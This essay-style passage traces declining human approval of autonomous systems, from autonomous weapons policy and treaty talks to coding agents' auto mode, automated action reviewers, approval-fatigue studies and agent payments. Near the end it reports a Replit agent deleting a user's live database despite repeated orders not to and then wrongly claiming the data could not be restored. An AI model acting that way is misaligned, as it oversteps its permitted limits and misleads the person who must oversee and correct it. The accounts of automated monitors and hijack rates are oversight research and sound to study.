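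Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to study the dangers to American troops. He asked the Pentagon how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons, as well as semi-autonomous ones and software that recommends targets. Patriot missile systems had already shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

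The most public argument of 2026 about the level of autonomy was over a contract. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use them in fully autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch describes as selecting and engaging targets with no human involvement. It also refused to allow mass surveillance. The Pentagon held that the law and its own policy, not a supplier, should limit how it used a model. The dispute became public in February, and the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in court.

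Both sides had a serious case. Anthropic was not elected, and an army can hardly rely on a system that its maker might switch off during a war. But the company knows better than military commanders do how its models fail, and no American law forbade the use it was worried about. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the refusal on reliability, writing in February that current models were not dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove necessary.

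Amodei also called partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracies. Anthropic set its limit openly, with a date and a reason, which seldom happens according to the theory of practice. But it set the limit one step beyond what armies were already doing and accepted everything short of it. If Anthropic had drawn the same line in 2012, drones that finish an attack after losing contact with their pilot would have been much closer to it.

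The government then made its position general policy. Under the June memo, agencies must use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can disable, materially modify or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of at most a year. The Next Web's June article *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* takes this to mean that a company cannot withdraw a deployed model even over safety concerns, and describes the feud as ongoing. It is less clear whether the memo also rules out a limit that both parties write into a contract at the start. If it does, and "appropriate" stays undefined, the amount of human judgment will depend on what commanders get used to.

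### Talks by consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members began holding informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and moved the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 member governments can block a decision.

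Governments at the talks defined lethal autonomous weapons very differently. France argued in 2016 that these were weapons of the future and that existing automatic systems did not count. A Chinese working paper of 2022 proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" systems, which it described as lethal, free of human involvement from start to finish, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Few generals would want such a system, and a ban in those terms would not have affected any weapon in service or most of those in development.

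In 2022, France, Germany and several other European states proposed banning systems wholly outside human control and regulating the rest. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted to go further, and in 2026 they joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in pressing for a binding protocol. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and in a 2018 paper submitted to the Geneva meeting it argued that automated target selection can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians.

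In that paper, the United States came about as close as any government has to defending machine targeting as right, not just necessary. But it defended machine targeting only in principle, not for any weapon it admits to having. When US officials talk about building such weapons, they appeal to necessity. The Congressional Research Service summarises their position as that the country may be "compelled" to develop them if its competitors do.

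### The draft text

By July 2026 the expert group had a detailed draft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reviews it and urges states to keep it as a baseline. The draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. States would have to test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions and ensure that the functions that identify, select and attack targets are predictable and reliable. The draft would also require human judgement and control, and it includes four practical measures for carrying out that requirement.

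The negotiators have described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase looks like a compromise between the campaigners, who use "control", and the Pentagon, which uses "appropriate" and "judgment". Similar wording has appeared elsewhere since 2012. The Cove, an Australian army website, quotes NATO's principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and a British formula, "context-appropriate human involvement". It is hard to prove who borrowed from whom, but if the American directive was the model, then deliberate rule-making led in Geneva as well, at least on vocabulary. But the shared vocabulary doesn't set a level of human control. A British or American officer could call ten seconds for a human decision either appropriate or absurd without misreading the text.

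The July draft also dropped a clause from the May and December 2025 versions that would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which are military however they are used. Other objects become targets only through their location, use or intended purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that had learned to attack that bus could easily strike it after the civilians had returned. The clause would have allowed Phalanx to keep shooting at missiles and Harpy at radars, but it would have prohibited sending a drone to pick its own target at a petrol station, as Russia did in Zaporizhzhia.

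The clause partly took existing weapons as its baseline, and the older systems would easily have met it. But the ICRC's reason for it was the risk of error, which would apply even if Phalanx had never existed. Negotiators may have dropped the clause because practice had moved on, or simply to keep a reluctant government in the talks. The working paper records that the restriction disappeared but not who wanted it removed.

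The ICRC also objects that the draft does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It warns that these weapons, if developed, might also be used in law enforcement. The ban it wants would be stricter than existing law and would rule out what Ukraine reportedly tried at Chasiv Yar in 2024.

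### November 2026

The expert group's last session ended on 4 September. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that US and Russian opposition might prevent any agreement. The decision then passed to the convention's review conference in November.

Supporters of a treaty had reason to hope. In October, the seven-country group asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within a year. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of two years, that would still end in a "draft protocol" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Six days later, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the United Nations. During the conference, the ICRC appealed to governments to "act now to preserve meaningful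 human control" (ICRC, 2026, *Autonomous weapons*).

The conference ran a day late and finished on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that American and Russian opposition prevented one. The delegates kept Schialer's timetable and gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, but asked it to draw up "an international instrument" rather than his "protocol". They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is over. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots considered the mandate diluted.

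The absence of a rule does not show that governments accept autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting or being open to negotiating such an instrument, and a vote for a UN resolution commits a government to very little. Still, a majority of those taking part argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. These governments lost because the forum's rules gave a veto to states that build the weapons, not because they had come to regard machine targeting as proper.

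Bode's version of the theory allows for this, since in her account it matters a great deal who performs a practice. Two military powers can keep a question open for years while their armies and others continue to develop habits. But this is a fairly visible use of power, and a diplomat in Geneva in November could see why there was no treaty without studying operating routines.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

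The same convention did once ban a weapon before armies had used it widely. Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for limits on blinding lasers in 1986, and the ICRC then brought together doctors, lawyers and officers to study the injuries. By 1995 the Pentagon had several laser projects under way, and a Chinese state company was marketing a laser that could blind soldiers at long range. That October, states agreed on a protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The Pentagon had reversed its position only weeks before, and it cancelled one of its portable lasers at about the same time.

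Deliberate rule-making clearly set the limit on blinding lasers, and it worked. But the ban still made room for the lasers armies already used to measure distances and guide bombs, which can also damage eyes. The protocol does not cover blindness caused incidentally by the legitimate military use of lasers, including use against optical equipment. Negotiators could separate the forbidden weapon from the useful ones because it had a distinct purpose and caused a distinct injury. That is much harder with autonomy, because the forbidden and permitted weapons may be the same drone with different software, and the useful version is already the one that can hit its target after losing radio contact.

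Landmines are the better comparison for a weapon already in use. Armies had laid them for decades, most had stocks of them, and soldiers considered them ordinary equipment. A treaty still banned them in 1997, which shows that long practice does not reliably make a weapon acceptable. The convention's members had tried to deal with mines the year before, but any member could block a consensus, and they agreed only on tighter restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention, without a veto, and they produced the Ottawa treaty in about a year. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

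Campaigners who have given up on consensus would like to repeat the process that produced the Ottawa treaty on landmines. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one that explodes through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the ICRC has already borrowed that phrase, almost unchanged, for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In one respect a mine is the simplest such weapon, because it attacks whoever sets off its sensor. After generations of using mines, most of the world's governments decided that this was wrong.

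It is now uncertain whether that decision will last. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Ottawa treaty. Russia, which had never joined it, was laying enormous numbers of mines across Ukraine, and the five governments said they could not do without a weapon their neighbour was using. They did not dispute the treaty's account of the harm mines do to civilians.

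## Coding agents and the decline of step-by-step approval

Armies rarely reveal how often operators overrule the software, but the makers of coding agents have records of millions of sessions. These agents write and change software on a person's computer, and the makers can count how often that person approved an action, refused one or stopped the agent halfway. In 2026 the makers began using these counts to argue that people should not have to approve every action.

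### From one request to ten actions

A session starts when the user types a request, such as fixing a bug that keeps logging customers out. The agent searches the project for the relevant files, reads them, edits some, runs the tests and tries again if a test fails. It stops when it has finished or needs an answer. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten actions per request, sometimes more than 100.

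Some of these actions can do damage that doesn't show in the finished code. A shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, can delete files or send data over the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes mistakes that agents made inside the company. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Another tried to restructure a live database.

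A permission prompt gives the user a chance to catch such a mistake. Under step approval, the agent pauses, shows the command, and waits for the user to allow or refuse it, though agents usually read files without asking. The user can often also choose not to be asked again about similar commands. Each such choice means fewer prompts in later sessions, so step approval can gradually decline without anyone deciding to give it up.

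### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published on 24 March, called these settings "purposefully conservative". They were safe, but users could not leave a large task running unattended. Some developers had responded by turning the permission checks off altogether, which Anthropic considered dangerous outside an isolated environment. Anthropic offered auto mode as a compromise, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. Auto mode was at first a preview for one kind of subscription. Users had to switch it on, and Anthropic recommended it only for isolated environments.

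Several small changes followed. In the spring, Anthropic made auto mode easier to select and let additional harmless commands run without a prompt. It also added a tool that finds common read-only actions in past sessions and proposes allowing them permanently. In July, it renamed the step-approval mode from "default" to "Manual", though sessions still started in that mode (release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*).

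On 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions began to start in auto mode instead of Manual, a change that *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) had announced a week earlier. In updates of 25 and 28 September, Anthropic (2026) extended the new default to interactive sessions on every plan, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed it in a check on 12 November. According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions still start in Manual if they run without a user present or belong to an organisation with special settings for American health-privacy law. Other users can switch back to Manual unless their employer has fixed the setting. Auto mode went from an optional preview to the default in less than five months.

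### A rival with a different default

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has relied less on approval prompts. By default it works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can edit the project's files and run routine commands, and it asks the user when it needs to go further. The sandbox makes most prompts unnecessary by limiting what a mistake can affect. Claude Code has one too, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that it reduced prompts by 84 per cent. GitHub's Copilot follows the same pattern.

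In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent judges the coding agent's requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions then stop for a person about 200 times less often. In the paper's example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approves 713 and refuses seven. In four of those seven cases the coding agent finds a safer way to continue, so only three reach the user.

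OpenAI has not made Auto-review the default. In September, users still had to enable it in the settings, and OpenAI's documentation advised them to begin most tasks in the mode that asks a person for approval. The company has loosened some smaller restrictions. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that in August it removed an approval policy under which Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted set.

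The two companies therefore sell similar agents with similar automatic reviewers but start their users at different levels of autonomy. Anthropic could argue that its reviewer is better. In a test it commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI already goes through Auto-review, so OpenAI evidently trusts it for its own staff and decided separately how much autonomy customers should start with.

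### The February study

Anthropic was studying its users before auto mode existed. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, used two sets of records. For Claude Code, the researchers could analyse whole sessions. For products that other companies build on Claude, they could see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, and they sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so they had Claude classify the tool calls.

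New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, ran Claude Code on full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. Anthropic explains both trends by saying that beginners check each action in advance and so seldom have to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

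The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, and only the extreme cases grew. The longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The increase was steady even as Anthropic released new models, whereas the company would have expected jumps if better models were the only cause. This is evidence, though not proof, against the idea that people grant autonomy simply in step with what the technology can do. Users may take weeks to find out how good a new model is, which would also produce a steady increase.

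In the products built by other companies, a person was involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The difference is partly because approving every step of a job with hundreds of steps takes too long. But people are therefore less involved in the tasks where an early mistake can affect the most later steps.

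Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. It cited an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. By the same date, the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two numbers measure different things, because METR's describes how long a human would need, in a test with no real consequences. Users may also be sensible to closely supervise a model that fails half the time on tasks of nearly five hours, so the gap is not necessarily a backlog that they will eventually clear, as the word "overhang" suggests.

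In the June study, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it. Each request from a novice set off about five actions, and each request from an expert about twelve. Claude judged expertise from the transcript, based on knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert on a script that closes the month's books. Experts also succeeded more often, so some of the extra autonomy came from people who were well placed to grant it. However, Anthropic left out sessions with no user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and have the least supervision.

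### Forty approvals or a third of an interruption

Together, the two studies give a rough idea of what changes when step-by-step approval ends. A typical session has four turns of about ten actions each, so approving each step could mean up to 40 approvals, though some actions never needed approval. An experienced user who interrupts 9 per cent of turns intervenes 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 times a session, or about once every three sessions. This comparison combines averages from studies of different periods and users, and experienced users may well have longer sessions.

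The decline looks smaller if we count refusals. By August, users were approving 97 per cent of the prompts they saw. At that rate, for someone who had been answering 40 prompts a session, the number of times they stop the agent would fall from 1.2 to 0.36 per session.

Interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight, though. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), but another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns pass without intervening. Presumably some of them were watching and saw nothing wrong while others weren't watching, but the records look the same in both cases.

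### Approval fatigue

People who answer too many prompts stop paying attention to them, which the industry calls approval fatigue. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented but only 3 per cent of individual actions, which is stronger evidence.

The company also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

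In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a developer's commentary, Willison (2026) agreed that people cannot stay alert through constant approval requests. He also noted that auto mode would have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through, and wanted more independent confirmation that it resists hidden malicious instructions. One could add that the testers were working in someone else's test environment and had nothing of their own to lose.

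An independent experiment had a less lopsided result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant handling everyday tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action separately let through about 40 per cent of those seven, compared with roughly 46 per cent for an automated reviewer modelled on existing products. The tasks were different from coding, and 18 prompts may be too few for fatigue to set in.

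The prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had auto-approve on. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. People reject plans far more often, perhaps because they can understand them. Anthropic's experiment shows that developers fail to catch dangerous commands with current prompts, but it did not test fewer and clearer prompts, which might work better.

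Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

The company has a commercial interest in reducing step-by-step approval. Its August announcement says that auto mode makes its newer models more practical to leave running for hours, and that business customers who adopt it submit about 25 per cent more code changes. The company would also lose customers if its agents destroyed their work, so it has reason to want the safety figures to be accurate as well as favourable. But it also commissioned the experiment, changed the default and sells the longer sessions.

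### Better-aimed oversight or less of it

In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users have moved their attention to where it is more useful. Several outside studies partly support this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversee an agent from configuration and planning through to later checks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary, and about half set limits in advance. Software also suits late checking, because a developer can test a change, compare it with the old version and often undo it.

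*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with oversight elsewhere. They tended to examine the remaining prompts less closely, and they did not use more safeguards. Overall, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents had done.

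Habit also contributes to the decline of step-by-step approval. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 40.2 per cent said they sometimes let the agent run with little monitoring. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Because these figures are self-reported, the real ones are probably higher. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) adds that developers now hand parts of supervision, especially reviewing, to other agents, although they keep some for themselves.

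Both readings seem to be right about different things. Most developers still care about the code, and 57 per cent of those whom Wu and colleagues surveyed watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. They mostly intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, and they pay less attention to the commands it runs. This is a reasonable way to find bugs, but it can easily miss a command that copies a password to another server, because that leaves no trace in the code. Auto mode is meant to cover this weakness. If it works, the agent's actions may be safer than before, although software rather than a person will be watching them.

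Auto mode also affects how often Claude stops to ask questions, which is another kind of oversight. In February, Anthropic emphasised that Claude often limits its own autonomy this way. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The November documentation says that auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions". Claude still asks when the user's request depends on it, but the new default weakens a safeguard that Anthropic had recommended to other developers six months before.

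### Who becomes an experienced user

The rise from 20 to 40 per cent may exaggerate how much individuals change. The February figures include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time of publication, a user had to average about five a day for five months. Users who disliked working this way, or lost work to a bad command, would probably have stopped before then. The auto-approve rate can therefore rise with experience because cautious users leave, even if nobody's habits change.

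People also differ a great deal from the start. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1 per cent. Most respondents used Claude Code, which means that many chose different levels of autonomy with the same product.

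Default settings also make the usage figures harder to interpret. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its defaults pushed beginners towards approving each action, so some of the later change may reflect users getting round to adjusting their settings. Since August the defaults have favoured auto mode, so users who never open the settings no longer count as people who approve every action. Future usage figures will be weak evidence of what users prefer unless the company separates those who chose a mode from those who kept the default.

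### Did users set the new default?

Many users had abandoned step-by-step approval before Anthropic did. In the summer of 2026, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. About 62 per cent of users had at some point used that setting or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Full auto-approve was still a minority habit in February, even among the most experienced users. As with the US Army's 1984 guidance on Patriot, everyday use eroded the cautious written standard set at the start.

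The steps were small until August. The change of default was an open decision with a date, an author and published reasons, as the rival explanation of open choice requires. But the reasons relied on how people already behaved. In its earlier account of building auto mode, Anthropic had written that for someone who approves every action carefully, the new mode was "arguably a regression". In August, the company instead compared it with the typical user's careless approval of prompts, and by that standard it was an improvement. This is close to what Bode and Huelss describe, except that the company said so in public.

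Acceptance of autonomy is stronger among developers than in any of the weapons cases. Armies that let software choose targets tend to deny it or plead necessity, whereas Trębacz and colleagues argue that asking a person less often is the more responsible course, because "approval friction harms security" when frustrated users turn all the protections off. Developers still set limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7 per cent would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56.1 per cent would never give it full administrator rights. Wu and colleagues found that 65 per cent want the agent to check with them before it changes critical or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues also warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only show that the user is tired. All these respondents build software, and the customers whose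 records are in the databases have not been consulted.

Carry-over began with the February study, which ended with advice to policymakers. Anthropic argued that because experienced users move away from approving individual actions, a requirement to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". This uses what users do as a reason for what the law should not require. The reasoning holds only if the approvals users gave up were doing little good, and the company's main evidence for that, the experiment with paid testers, came out only in August.

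The February study noted that software is unusually easy to test, and that people might hand over control more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, including apps used for work other than programming. The safety figures published with the announcement were for Claude Code.

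## Agents that spend money and use accounts

A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but people can't reliably take back an email or get a refund for the wrong plane ticket. If developers gave up step approval only because code is easy to test and repair, step approval should have survived in agents that shop, write to people and use their accounts. It did survive for payments at OpenAI, whose agents still had to ask before every purchase in November 2026. But by then people were supervising the steps before a payment much less closely than in early 2025.

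### What Operator had to ask

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to US subscribers on its Pro plan. The agent worked in its own web browser, looking at screenshots and using a cursor and keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that staff set the agent's limits by sorting actions according to how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Operator could search for shoes without approval but had to ask before buying them, and it refused to trade shares.

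OpenAI had evidence that asking users for confirmation was worthwhile. It gave 100 typical tasks to a version of the model without safeguards, which made 13 mistakes. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90 per cent. But the agent had to recognise when to ask, and it did so 92 per cent of the time on average in a test of 607 tasks.

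Operator also returned control of the browser to the user whenever a site required a password or card number, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). On email and financial sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. In an early reaction, Futurism quoted a user who was annoyed that Operator had not asked for help when it clearly needed to, but also compared watching it work to supervising a grandparent on Facebook.

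### From watch mode to a closed laptop

OpenAI's system cards, help pages and announcements give these rules for Operator and its main successors:

| Release | What the user had to approve or do | What the agent would not or could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Approve orders, emails and calendar deletions; type passwords and card details; keep watching on email and financial sites | Bank transactions, share trading, high-stakes decisions such as those on job applications |
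| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Approve purchases, emails and changes to document permissions; sign in personally; keep watching on sensitive sites | Account transfers, gambling, buying regulated goods |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, July 2026 | Approve actions that were hard to undo or created a financial or legal commitment | Sign in to any site or pay |
| The same browser, autumn 2026 | Approve the same actions; sign in to a site once until the session expires; approve each new site, unless the user changes the setting | Use sites that block agents |
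| ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 | Check the items and total, choose a card and pass a security check for every purchase | See the card details |

Unlike Operator, ChatGPT agent could run code, read a user's connected email and files, and repeat a task every week. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91 per cent of the tests that required it, which the company thought was an underestimate, and in all of those involving a financial transaction. The agent refused 89 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98 per cent for the last version of Operator. OpenAI kept watch mode but wrote that it might revisit that decision.

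The next change was less visible to users. Until March 2026, OpenAI had trained a single confirmation policy into its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes its two-part replacement: a platform rule for high-risk actions and a policy that outside developers can adapt to their own products. OpenAI can now change a rule quickly, whether to correct a bad one or loosen a good one. It also began testing new models for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which its researchers had earlier classed as a deceptive behaviour, so by the company's own standards a model could be at fault for asking too much as well as too little. Bode and Huelss would probably call this a procedural norm, although OpenAI wrote this one down and published it.

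In July 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, a product for long office tasks. By then more than a million people were using the coding agent Codex for work outside software development, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). ChatGPT Work could run scheduled tasks while the user was away, and a second model reviewed important actions involving connected tools. However, its browser was at first more restricted than ChatGPT agent's. A task would stop if a website required a sign-in or a payment, according to OpenAI's help page from that month, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

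That restriction lasted about three months. By November OpenAI had rewritten the page. The agent could now stay signed in to a website between tasks and keep working after the user had closed the computer. The new examples include reconciling invoices and updating accounting records. The page no longer lists Watch mode, which would have paused such a task when the user left, as a safeguard. The agent still asks before visiting a new website, but users can choose "Auto approve", which lets ChatGPT check the address itself and ask only if something looks unsafe. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, offers a similar choice through three permission modes, including "Manual", which was previously called "Ask before acting".

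User approval of the final commitment changed much less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests, the company's main models of the previous several months asked for approval before 98 to 100 per cent of financial transactions and in 91 to 94 per cent of the cases covered by the general policy. OpenAI had revised the test since Operator, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but they give no sign that models were learning to skip asking for approval.

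In late September OpenAI launched "dots", which are always-on personal agents. A dot looks for useful things to do without being asked, but it does this background research with read-only tools. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's story of a tester whose dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it after he approved. The dot had taken over deciding what needed doing, but it still needed his permission to act.

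OpenAI's Dots agents could make purchases from 13 November. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a selling point. Users who once approved a payment by clicking "yes" in a chat window now have to give a fingerprint, a face scan or something similar, so step approval for payments has become stricter. But in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) quotes the company as expecting that users will be able to delegate more over time.

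### Buying with nobody there

The payments industry had already designed a way for agents to buy things without a person's final approval. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. VentureBeat noted that agents at the time typically did not buy anything without a person's express approval. Under AP2, a person can either see and approve the final order, or approve conditions in advance and be absent when the agent buys.

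DeepLearning.AI's *Agents of Commerce* gives the example of someone who wants a particular pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. With invented prices, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The buyer signs an intent mandate for that model in her size, at no more than $90, before the end of the month. The signature is cryptographic, so others can check later that she agreed to these terms and that nobody has altered them.
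2. The agent watches the shops. When one offers the shoes for $84, the agent decides that the offer meets her conditions. If several shops qualify, it also chooses between them.
3. The shop signs a checkout that lists the exact item and price. The agent then presents a payment mandate containing a hash of that checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
4. The payment processor accepts or refuses, and returns a signed receipt.

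If the agent pays $120, the buyer can show that she never agreed to that price, which leaves the agent's provider, the shop and the bank to argue over the loss. If the shop sends the wrong shoes, the signed checkout is evidence against the shop. But if the shoes match the mandate and she dislikes the colour, she bears the loss unless the shop takes returns. AP2 mostly provides evidence for such disputes, although *The Rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, lists liability among the problems the protocol is meant to solve. Card-network rules, contracts and national law still determine who pays.

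The hard case is an agent that misinterprets a broad mandate. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but this limit doesn't apply if the cardholder gave someone authority to make the purchase. A buyer who signed for "a good present under $200" and received something useless would struggle to show that she hadn't authorised it. Step approval carries a similar risk for the user. ChatGPT Wallet preserves card protections for "eligible disputes", but a user who has checked the total and given a fingerprint can hardly claim later that she didn't agree to the purchase.

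People have long authorised payments in advance, through subscriptions, standing orders and instructions to buy shares below a certain price. A bank can carry out those instructions without interpreting them. With AI agents, software now decides whether an offer is what the buyer meant, which matters more when her instructions are loosely written.

Payment systems are only beginning to support agents that buy things on their own. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, writes that today's systems assume a person is present at checkout. In June 2026 Visa agreed to connect its payment tools to OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that users would set spending caps, permitted merchants and approval requirements, so that agents could eventually buy without a manual checkout each time. Visa would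 handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. When OpenAI launched its wallet five months later, it still included a check on every purchase.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had told it repeatedly to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. The deletion was possible because Lemkin's ban existed only as an instruction in a conversation, while the agent still had the technical ability to delete the records.

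Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application would not handle its real data. It also promised easier recovery and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These were changes to permissions and defaults, made within days, and separate databases later became a standard part of the product.

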